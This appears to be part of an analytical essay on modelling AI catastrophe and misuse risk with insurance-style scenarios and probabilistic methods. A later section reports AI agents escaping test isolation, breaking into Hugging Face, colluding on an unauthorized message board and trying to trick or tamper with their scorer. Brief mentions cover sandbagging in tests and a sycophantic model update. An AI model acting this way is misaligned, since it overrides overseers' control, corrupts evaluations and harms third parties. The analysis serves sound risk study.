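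The table keeps the blocked model's ability fixed, but closed models improve as well. Suppose the next closed model would allow 20 successes per 100 people without safeguards, and the open-weight model has reached 10%. A safeguard on the new closed model would prevent 67% of the harm, compared with 58% for the first safeguard, but the number of successes that remain would rise from 4.2 to 6.6. The percentage is what a developer needs to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, but a government worried about the danger to the public needs the number of remaining successes.

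### The case for delay

If open-weight models match today's closed models within a year, much of the effect of a safeguard on a closed model is to delay misuse. Delay can still prevent a lot of harm. If 100 new would-be misusers appear every month and the figures in the first example hold for six months, the safeguard prevents about 35 successes in that time. Some of the people it stops may try again later with a better open-weight model, but others will have lost interest.

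Delay also gives defenders what AISI describes as preparation time, in which those with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to fix the weaknesses that a new closed model can exploit, and starts when the model is released. If the model had no safeguards, the hospital would be exposed for all nine months. With safeguards, it is exposed only after open-weight models catch up, so for two months if that takes seven months, or five if it takes four.

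This argument depends on defenders using the time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos argues against releasing dangerous capabilities openly, noting that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This also means that many hospitals won't be ready after four months, or even seven.

Safeguards can also block defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, partly on the grounds that defenders need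 tools as capable as the attackers'. A developer could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, as OpenAI does with its models' restricted cyber features.

The Firefox result points to a different limit. The attacks exploited flaws whose fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users, and programmers will keep publishing fixes. A hospital that uses the delay to repair a list of known flaws is protected only against those. If it learns to install updates within days, it will also be better protected against flaws nobody has found yet.

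## When is a fixed scenario more useful than a probability?

Insurers can often work out what a disaster would cost them even when they have no idea how likely it is. In a stress-test scenario, someone describes an event in detail and everyone exposed to it calculates their losses, without having to estimate its probability. For example, RMS suggested that terrorism insurers use a truck-bomb scenario to limit their losses.

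### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's is a market of separate syndicates, each of which insures risks with its own investors' money. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* describes the events that Lloyd's uses to test both single syndicates and the whole market. Every syndicate must report its estimated loss from each scenario on a compulsory list, which includes a Florida windstorm, a Californian earthquake, terrorism and cyber risks. Lloyd's adds up the estimates, so it can see a concentration of losses that no syndicate could see alone. Each syndicate also writes two scenarios of its own, for large losses that the compulsory ones miss. Syndicates must report on more specialized scenarios, such as an aviation collision, only if their losses would exceed a threshold.

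Scenario results limit how much insurance a syndicate can sell. Lloyd's guidance *CPG 2026 cat risk reporting* caps a syndicate's loss from a scenario at 80% of the sum of its required capital and forecast profit before reinsurance, and at 30% of that sum after reinsurance. If capital and profit total £200 million, the limits are £160 million and £60 million. A windstorm that costs £150 million is within the first limit, but if reinsurers would pay only £70 million of that, the remaining £80 million exceeds the second. The syndicate then has to buy more reinsurance or insure fewer buildings.

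The limits don't depend directly on how often windstorms happen, although syndicates use probabilistic models to calculate their capital. The scenarios therefore act as a check on those models. Even if a syndicate's model gives an earthquake almost no chance of happening, the syndicate can't risk more than 30% of its capital and profit on it.

For syndicates with their own capital models, the limits don't apply to the two scenarios they write themselves. This may be sensible, because a limit would give syndicates a reason to write mild scenarios. For 2027, Lloyd's has added a return that collects a description of each of these scenarios, according to *Cat risk reporting*. Without a description, nobody can tell whether a loss is small because the syndicate is safe or because the scenario is mild.

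### The Treasury's yearly attack

The US Treasury gives terrorism insurers a new scenario every year (Federal Register, 2026). In its *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists blow up a cargo plane over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware helps to disable a large cloud provider. The form specifies the damage to buildings in three zones, up to 500 metres from the explosion. A quarter of cloud services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, another after 72 and the rest after 168, so the average outage is about three days.

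Insurers calculate their total loss and then divide it among their customers, themselves, their reinsurers and the government. The Federal Insurance Office published the results in June 2026.

| Type of insurer | Property and workers' injuries | Cyber policies | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger US insurers | $0.7 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Foreign insurers | $0.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
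| Captives (insurers owned by their customers) | $0.04 billion | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion |

The total is roughly $14.5 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark. Almost 90% of it comes from cyber policies. Captives would bear hardly any of the property damage but more than a third of the cyber losses, and would receive nearly half of the government's payments. This breakdown is useful to know however unlikely the attack is. The government would later recover its payments through a surcharge on all commercial policyholders.

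The total can overstate what one attack would cost the market, because each insurer has to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cause it the largest loss. Suppose one insurer would lose $300 million if provider X failed and $100 million if provider Y failed, and a second insurer the reverse. Their answers add up to $600 million, but either failure would cost them $400 million combined. The total can also be too low, because it leaves out legal liability claims and small insurers, which don't have to answer.

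The scenario also requires insurers to assume that the Treasury quickly certifies the attack as terrorism and that exclusions for critical infrastructure don't apply. These assumptions make insurers' answers comparable, but they leave out the kind of legal dispute that decided who paid for the losses from NotPetya.

The Treasury uses the answers to judge how the federal backstop would work. Unlike Lloyd's, it doesn't limit any insurer's losses. The Federal Insurance Office also estimates average annual cyber losses and exceedance curves with a probabilistic model that runs 10,000 simulations. It evidently regards fixed scenarios and probabilistic models as complements.

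### Worst cases for a whole country

The UK government's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, includes a "reasonable worst case" for each danger. The responsible department describes the worst plausible form of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. Emergency planners use this scenario to decide how much to prepare for.

The register combines fixed scenarios with rough probabilities, because officials score each worst case from one to five for likelihood as well as impact. Each likelihood score covers a band of probabilities. One band runs from 1% to 5%, so two risks with the same score can differ fivefold in probability. Officials need much less evidence to choose a band than to estimate a single figure, but the bands are too wide for comparing two risks closely.

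A worst case can also direct attention to the wrong event. The 2017 register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, but only about 100 from a newly emerging infectious disease. COVID-19, a newly emerging disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The country's public inquiry into the pandemic recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on single worst cases and consider a wider range of scenarios for each risk.

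Lloyd's publishes systemic-risk scenarios with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. It explains in *Research methodology* that they cover unlikely events that would harm several sectors or national economies, or a globally important company. They are meant to help people think creatively about plausible futures, and they don't replace the compulsory scenarios. Because nobody has to calculate anything for them, their writers can consider stranger events, but insurers can also ignore alarming results.

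### A decision on which the two methods disagree

Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of capital has $10 million a year to spend on one of two precautions. It could turn away some customers who depend on the same cloud provider, which would cut its loss in a long outage from $10 billion to $4 billion. Or it could help customers pay for flood barriers, which would cut its loss in a large flood from $1 billion to $600 million.

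| | Cloud outage | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss with the precaution | $4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Estimated frequency | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 20 years |
| Average saving per year | $6 million | $20 million |

An insurer using a scenario test would choose to turn customers away, because the outage would bankrupt it and the flood wouldn't. On average, however, the flood barriers save more than three times as much, and by that measure turning customers away doesn't seem worth its cost.

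The insurer might know the flood's frequency fairly well from river records, but "once in 1,000 years" for the outage could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The two savings would be equal if the outage happened once in 300 years, which is well within that range. The table gives both frequencies in the same form, which makes the outage figure look more reliable than it is. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one accident in 33,000 reactor-years had the same false precision.

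If the insurer's first concern is survival, it should limit its exposure to the cloud provider, unless it has good evidence that the outage is far rarer than it thinks. A government choosing between the same precautions would have more reason to go by the averages, because it doesn't risk bankruptcy. It would still need to judge whether the outage is likelier than once in 300 years, but that is easier than estimating how likely it is.

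However, planners can't use scenarios to rank spending without some idea of how often each event occurs. An asteroid impact would cost more than either event, so a budget based only on the size of the loss would go entirely to asteroids.

Scenarios are easier to audit than probabilities. An inspector can check whether an insurer counted every policy within 500 metres of the explosion in Ashburn and applied the specified damage. For a frequency of once in 1,000 years, the inspector can only ask how someone arrived at it.

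But an insurer with $1 billion of property 600 metres from the explosion would pass that test and report no property damage. Changing the location each year makes it harder for insurers to arrange their portfolios around the test, but also harder to see whether a particular concentration is growing. The Treasury partly covers this gap by asking insurers on its form where their largest concentrations are. This works for buildings because they have addresses, but it is much harder to list the places where a policy depends on a piece of software.

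### AI stress tests so far

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. It wanted firms to prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reported that neither body was running AI-specific cyber or market tests at the time. The committee also asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. Designation would give regulators powers to investigate those providers, which could help them write a realistic scenario.

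The committee had accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee published the replies from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). But a regulator can be active on AI without running a stress test. In July, Trout and colleagues were still urging the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises insurers), the Council of Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission or prompt work on AI catastrophe scenarios.

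In January Lloyd's was also developing scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop", according to the association of Lloyd's insurers (LMA, 2026). The *2025 Market Wide Scenario Exercise Report* (2026) describes an exercise Lloyd's runs each year in which firms practise their response to operational disruption.

The Prudential Regulation Authority tried a different format in May 2026. It gave insurers a scenario in instalments over several weeks, and some responded with daily meetings and stand-in boards, according to LMA. This format tests managers' decisions as well as insurers' portfolios. It would suit an AI failure whose cause and extent became clear gradually, because firms would have to decide whether to switch off a system before they knew what was wrong with it.

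The Ashburn attack is probably the closest thing to an official AI scenario with published losses, since many AI services run in data centres like those in Ashburn. But no AI system misbehaves in it. The UK's 2023 risk register mentioned AI among its long-term "chronic" risks, but it gave no worst case for those risks.

### Writing the stories and pricing them separately

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine scenarios with probabilities. (This is Carson Ezell, not the Barry Ezell who defended the government's event tree.) The paper argues that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is that nobody has a list of the events that need probabilities. It divides events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. The aim is to imagine events in the third group before they happen.

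The procedure takes the Treasury's terrorism scenarios as its model and has six steps.

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that really happen.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one.
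5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

The Treasury asks only for the loss, so the frequency in the second step is the main addition.

The paper adds up the losses with a jump process, a running total that stays level until a catastrophe happens and then jumps by the cost. If *N*(*t*) catastrophes have happened by time *t*, and they cost *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on, the total is

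*J*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*).

Suppose catastrophes of kind *k* happen at a rate of λₖ a year and cost ξₖ on average, with a standard deviation of σₖ. The expected loss per year, or average annual loss, is the sum of λₖ × ξₖ over all kinds, and the variance is the sum of λₖ × (σₖ² + ξₖ²). The full model also has a gradual trend for slow-moving harm, but the procedure leaves it out and estimates only the jumps caused by catastrophes.

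Suppose the underwriters have considered one kind of event that has happened and two that someone has imagined.

| Event | Frequency per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | 0.2 | $500 million | $100 million |
| Imagined, A | 0.01 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined, B | 0.002 | $100 billion | $200 million |

The expected loss is $500 million a year, five times the estimate from the record alone. If each event always costs its average, the standard deviation rises by a factor of 22, from about $220 million to $4.9 billion. The imagined events therefore increase the estimated spread of losses much more than the estimated average.

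Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who notices each imagined event with probability π instead of speculating systematically. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λₖ × ξₖ for each kind. If π is 25%, the average estimate is $200 million a year, which is $300 million too low.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the comparison treats the underwriters' estimates as the standard. Adding possible losses always raises the total, even if the estimates are wrong. If event B happens only once in 50,000 years, the true expected loss is $302 million, and the unsystematic analyst's $200 million is closer than the underwriters' $500 million. The paper allows for errors in the estimated losses, but in that part of the model it assumes they average zero.

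The calculation also has to combine the stories correctly. Suppose one story describes a $1 billion loss every ten years and another a $100 billion loss every thousand years. Each adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, for a total of $200 million. Multiplying the average of the two frequencies by the average of the two losses would instead give more than $2.5 billion. The paper estimates the expected loss as one frequency times one average loss, which works only if the average weights each loss by its frequency.

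It is also unclear which events the frequency covers. The paper's main example is a Treasury scenario in which a bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The chance of exactly that event is practically zero, so an underwriter has to estimate the frequency of similar attacks. An underwriter who counts only attacks in Atlanta will give a much lower figure than one who includes every large American city. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question which details matter. The agency would have to define each class of events before asking for its frequency, and make sure no two classes overlap, or it would count some losses twice.

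### Why keep the writers and the underwriters apart?

The separation mainly guards against exaggeration. Someone who has just written a vivid account of a catastrophe may come to think it likely. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can be sceptical and give it a very low frequency. The separation probably also helps the writers, who might stick to safe stories if they had to defend the probability of each one.

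Carpenter and colleagues show that the separation improves the estimate if the underwriters' judgment of frequency gets sufficiently better as catastrophes get larger. But they offer no evidence that it does. The largest catastrophes have the least data, so it is at least as plausible that the underwriters' judgment gets worse. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the procedure could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology for no good reason. Carpenter and colleagues find this more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance an extreme one.

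A scenario with a very unreliable frequency estimate can still be valuable if it shows where someone could have stopped the disaster. The paper therefore recommends detailed scenarios with at least one step at which a different decision would have prevented the loss. It advises producing further rounds of scenarios as long as the next round is worth more than it costs to write and underwrite. This rule is hard to apply because the value of the next round depends on an event nobody has thought of yet.

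The paper acknowledges several other limits. Its model treats catastrophes as independent, but one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks, and a failed power grid could bring down transport and financial markets. Writers may favour events that are dramatic or resemble what they already know. A group that has imagined a hundred disasters may also become overconfident and underestimate what it has missed.

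Publication, the fifth step, raises the hardest problem. Criminals could learn from the stories, and the paper suggests that a misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers didn't intend, might avoid the harmful actions people had described and choose one they hadn't. The paper therefore suggests keeping some stories secret. But secrecy makes it harder to share and combine information about the scenarios, and it prevented outsiders from checking the government's bioterrorism assessment.

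## What have AI misuse estimates taken from these methods?

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which describes a method for estimating the harm that people might do with AI. The same month it published a trial of the method on cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Like the US government's bioterrorism assessment, the method divides an attack into steps and relies on experts for most of the numbers, so it makes sense to test it against the criticisms of that assessment.

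### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

The method has six steps.

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The researchers' lists gave 560 combinations, which they cut to nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past.
2. Describe each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
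3. Estimate the factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each factor, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by repeated random simulation.

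The table shows the calculation with invented figures for ransomware attacks on small firms.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 22% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1 | 0% |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $56 million | 2.8 | 100% |

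Because the factors multiply, the last column uses logarithms. For example, log 1.5 is 39% of log 2.8.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each necessary stage. Murray and colleagues take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, and assume that an attack fails if any necessary stage fails. Four stages with chances of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20% give the 2% in the table. If AI raised the last chance to 30%, the overall chance would rise to 3%. A defender can compare the stages to find the bottleneck.

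### Experts and their stand-ins

The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI system could reliably solve. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed and revised their answers.

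The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates twice for a single scenario. This can take up to a month of part-time work, so human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists. One human expert then checked its figures for implausible values.

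For the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. Murray and colleagues report that the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

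The human experts disagreed with one another too, especially about quantities. One gave a figure three times lower than the level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that level. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

### What the trial found

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. Modelled damage rose further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

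The phishing result has a weak basis because neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), the main skill in phishing. The language model's written reasons include AI's ability to personalize emails, which is plausible, but a score on hacking puzzles is poor evidence of how much personalization helps.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected damage fell. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, that the model often gave narrower ranges than those used for the baseline. They calculate the average of an unbounded quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose the damage from an attack without AI has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $10 million, which gives an average of $2.4 million. If the estimate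 with AI has a best guess of $1.1 million and a range from $0.9 million to $1.5 million, the average is $1.1 million. The best guess has risen by 10%, but the average has fallen by more than half.

### Parts borrowed from other industries

Nuclear engineers supplied much of the method, including the structured use of expert judgment and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes. Simulation is common in both nuclear safety and finance. The resulting estimates could be used as they are in aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. SaferAI hopes that governments will eventually set comparable limits on the expected damage from AI.

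Insurance contributed less. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a companion paper, mentions it mainly as an industry where modelling has reduced risk. Unlike insurers' catastrophe models, the method doesn't build a catalogue of individual events and their losses, so it doesn't produce an exceedance curve.

The companion paper also compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five industries combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. The paper expresses doubt that developers can offer such guarantees for current AI systems, whose internal workings they don't fully understand.

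### Do attackers' choices respond?

The main fault of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment was that it held attackers' choices fixed. SaferAI's method improves on this because experts give new estimates of the number of attackers and attempts for each level of AI ability. But they estimate these numbers directly, without working out what criminals would prefer to do. The method also treats each scenario separately. If a defence halves the success rate of ransomware against small firms, the model halves the damage, without accounting for gangs that would switch to large firms or fraud.

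The simulation also doesn't make the number of attackers depend on their chance of success, though the researchers acknowledge that more people would probably attack if success were likelier. Suppose an expert thinks gangs will have either a 5% or a 15% chance of success, and that there will be either 50 or 150 gangs, with even odds in both cases. If the two are independent, the average is 10 successes for each round of attempts. If the larger number of gangs always goes with the larger chance, the average is 12.5, a quarter more. The simulation takes all the numbers in each run from the same expert, so it reflects that some experts are more pessimistic than others about everything, but it doesn't capture this kind of link within a single expert's uncertainty.

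Attackers also learn from their failures. The companion paper gives the example of a phishing gang whose first 100 failures will inform its 101st attempt, so a model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

Murray and colleagues accept that criminals, police and defenders constantly react to one another, and conclude that analysts will have to keep updating and replacing the models. Like the government's event tree, such models are good enough for tracking risk over time, but using them to compare defences is laborious.

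The trial leaves out improvements in defence because its authors expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and it assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Both choices tend to raise the estimates. The authors suggest later adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past an AI system's safeguards. This factor would need to account for open-weight models and other substitutes. Otherwise, attackers who had only switched tools would be counted as stopped.

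### Detail, checking and use

SaferAI avoided some of the excessive detail of the 2006 assessment. It considered mapping every route through a typical computer network, but decided that the data were too sparse and that the expert judgments needed might be impossible to collect. It also didn't ask how AI would change any probability that was already above 85%. Even so, the nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, and hardly any data link a benchmark score to real crime. Using a language model makes the estimates easier to produce but adds no evidence about criminals. The model's answers were also sometimes incoherent, predicting less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions said that the system could solve all the easier ones too.

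Outsiders can check far more of this work than they could of the bioterrorism assessment. The papers give the formulas, the questions put to experts and a full example of a scenario, and their authors promised to release the language model's prompts and code. Someone who thinks there are 20 ransomware groups rather than 50 can change the figure and see how the result changes.

Reproducing a calculation doesn't show that its inputs are right. The researchers tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one scenario, and an expert can spot an absurd figure without knowing the correct one. As a better test, SaferAI plans to publish predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. One of its models already predicts that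 each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, an increase that security companies should be able to see in their own data. The bioterrorism assessment made no prediction that anyone could check so soon.

Murray and colleagues advise against relying on their exact figures, but think the comparisons between scenarios can still help set priorities. That is doubtful when the language model's errors differ between types of estimate. Its probability estimates agreed with those of human experts, but its quantity estimates were much lower, so scenarios in which AI mainly increases the number of attacks may rank too low.

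The results also show only how uncertain experts are about the average damage per year, not how much damage varies between years. Suppose everyone agreed that a $10 billion attack had a 1% chance of happening each year. The model's chart would show a single spike at the average, $100 million, even though there would be no damage in 99 years out of 100. A developer could compare that average with a limit, but an insurer couldn't use it to decide how much capital to hold. The researchers recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

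### Other models of AI misuse

SaferAI's two method papers describe several alternatives, which allow for adaptation in different ways or to different degrees. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 incidents to find the costliest stages of typical cyberattacks, then measured how much AI reduced the cost of those stages. Costs help predict behaviour because attackers choose partly on that basis. To make a forecast, an analyst would also need to know what attackers gain.

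Righetti (2025) estimates how much the probability of a man-made epidemic would rise if AI gave more science students a key laboratory skill. In this estimate, AI changes the number of capable people, but the kind of attack, by a lone terrorist, is fixed in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) multiply the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows, using broad bands instead of exact figures. They also list adversarial exploitation among the processes that can make a hazard worse, which at least prompts the analyst to consider how an opponent might react. Perrier (2025) uses methods in which the outcome of each stage depends on the stage before. This corrects the common mathematical error of treating the stages as independent, but it does not account for an attacker who abandons the whole route for another.

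### The Hugging Face incident

All these methods start from a person who wants to do harm. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' behavior as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

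METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said that they were trying to steal solutions to the test. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had done it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Some agents were looking for solutions,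 or for passwords and computing resources that others could use.

OpenAI agrees that the agents thought a great deal about the scorer, though it also calls looking up solutions a primary cause of the incident. The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test didn't run the check the agents expected, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

These accounts of the agents' aim are well supported but not certain. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, and relied heavily on AI systems they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what caused its behaviour. METR has called for deeper investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produces them.

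### Would a list of attackers have included it?

The nine cybercrime scenarios include many of the methods that the agents used, and technology companies are among their targets. But the attackers range from hobbyists to governments, and none of them breaks into a company to pass a test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions an AI agent as a possible new kind of attacker and acknowledges that its selection of scenarios favours familiar ones. It says this might be justified because novel scenarios would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The incident happened about seven months later. Novel scenarios may still account for a small share of the damage, since ordinary cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but a list that covers most of the damage can leave out the event that a developer most needs to prevent.

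The method estimates how much AI multiplies an existing level of crime, so adding unsupervised AI agents to the list of attackers wouldn't be enough. Without AI, the level of break-ins by such agents is zero, and an analyst would have to estimate their frequency with no existing level to start from.

It is also unclear how to count AI agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The benchmarks in SaferAI's method measure a single agent making one attempt. Suppose an attack requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. If 700 agents work independently, the chance that at least one of them makes both is 7%. If they share what they find, the chance that the group makes both is over 99%.

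Adversarial risk analysis, which derives an attacker's choices from its aims and beliefs, partly fits this case. It can represent an attacker with a mistaken belief, such as the agents' belief about the scorer. An analyst who had assumed that the agents wanted to pass and that they expected a check on their methods might well have predicted that they would look for information about the scorer. But the analyst would have had to think of that aim in advance. The standard calculation also gives each simulated attacker one fixed set of aims, whereas OpenAI reports that agents adopted goals from one another and that some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group.

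A worst-case model has an advantage here because the defender doesn't have to guess the agent's motive correctly. A defender who looked for the most damaging thing an agent could do from inside the test environment would have considered an attack on another company. The agents used some previously unknown software flaws, so the defender couldn't have listed every route, but could have planned for the isolation to fail.

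### Which parts survive a change of attacker

Writing out the path to harm is useful whether the attacker is a person or a program. For the Hugging Face incident, the path might be that agents get out of isolation, a monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff recognize its importance and stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. A model that treated detection as the end of the attack would have left out that decision. If the alarm has a 90% chance of going off and staff have a 50% chance of acting on it, the chance of stopping the agents is 45%, and even a perfect alarm would raise it only to 50%. Sensitivity checks like this one are as useful for AI agents as for terrorists, and experts can estimate how staff will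 respond to an alarm without knowing why an agent caused it.

AI estimates need a different source for frequencies. Insurers assume that the rate of hurricanes stays roughly stable, but OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, because training had rewarded them. However, a developer can run the same attacker thousands of times, which no terrorism analyst can do. If 1,000 test runs produce no break-out, the true rate is probably below 0.3% per run. That still allows 30 break-outs in the next 10,000 runs, and the limit applies only to that version of the model under those conditions. SaferAI's researchers also warn that an AI system might deliberately perform badly when tested, which would lower the estimate in every scenario at once.

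Defences can also fail against AI agents that don't know about them, whereas a terrorist has to notice a defence before working around it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased their message board. By 8 July, other agents had set up a new one. They didn't need to know about the repair, because they had the same kind of training and the same kind of impossible task as the earlier agents, and so were likely to look for a similar workaround.

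SaferAI's method partly accounts for rapid improvements in AI. Because the experts estimate the risk at several levels of ability, an analyst can enter a new system's benchmark score to update the estimate without consulting them again. This stops working once AI can solve every task in the benchmark, because the score can't rise any further. It also depends on the relationship between scores and harm staying the same, but the experts based their answers on the criminals and defences of 2025.

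## Can insurers model one AI failure that hits many customers?

SaferAI's method estimates average damage, but an insurer also needs to know how many of its customers might claim at once for the same reason. This is called accumulation risk. It explains much of insurers' losses from lockdowns and NotPetya, and AI could create it in several ways.

### A thousand policies

Suppose 1,000 policyholders each have a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects ten losses a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the actual total will rarely be far from $10 million.

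Now suppose half of the 1,000 policyholders rely on the same AI model. Each policyholder has only a 0.5% chance per year of a loss of their own, but there is also a 1% chance per year that the shared model fails and costs each of its 500 users $1 million. The average total loss per year stays near $10 million, and half of it comes from the shared failure.

| | Independent losses | With a shared failure |
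|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $10 million | About $10 million |
| Typical year | $10 million | $5 million |
| 1-in-50-year total | $17 million | $11 million |
| 1-in-200-year total | $19 million | About $500 million |

The second portfolio looks safer until a shared failure happens. There is a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and an insurer that set its premiums from the claims in those years would charge about half of what it needed.

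Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Gomes (2026) explains in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* that when losses are independent, the standard deviation of total losses, relative to their average, shrinks with the square root of the number of policies. Going from 1,000 policies to 100,000 would cut it from 31% of the average to 3%. With the shared failure, the standard deviation stays at about five times the average however many policies the insurer sells, as long as half of its customers use the same model.

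### Where shared failures come from

Trout and colleagues describe several single points of failure, which are shared suppliers or components whose failure harms everyone who depends on them. The most obvious is the company that provides the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have about 80% of the market, so a flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on it.

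A deliberate change to a model can also cause a failure that affects many customers. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable. Many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. The update changed the model's behaviour for every user without an attack or an outage, but the episode doesn't show how much such a change might cost insurers.

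A provider can also withdraw a model. *Machine State of Mind*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the modelling firm CyberCube, gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. The US government forced the model's withdrawal three days after its release in June 2026, and it returned on 1 July. Few businesses can have come to depend on it in three days, but losing a model they had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

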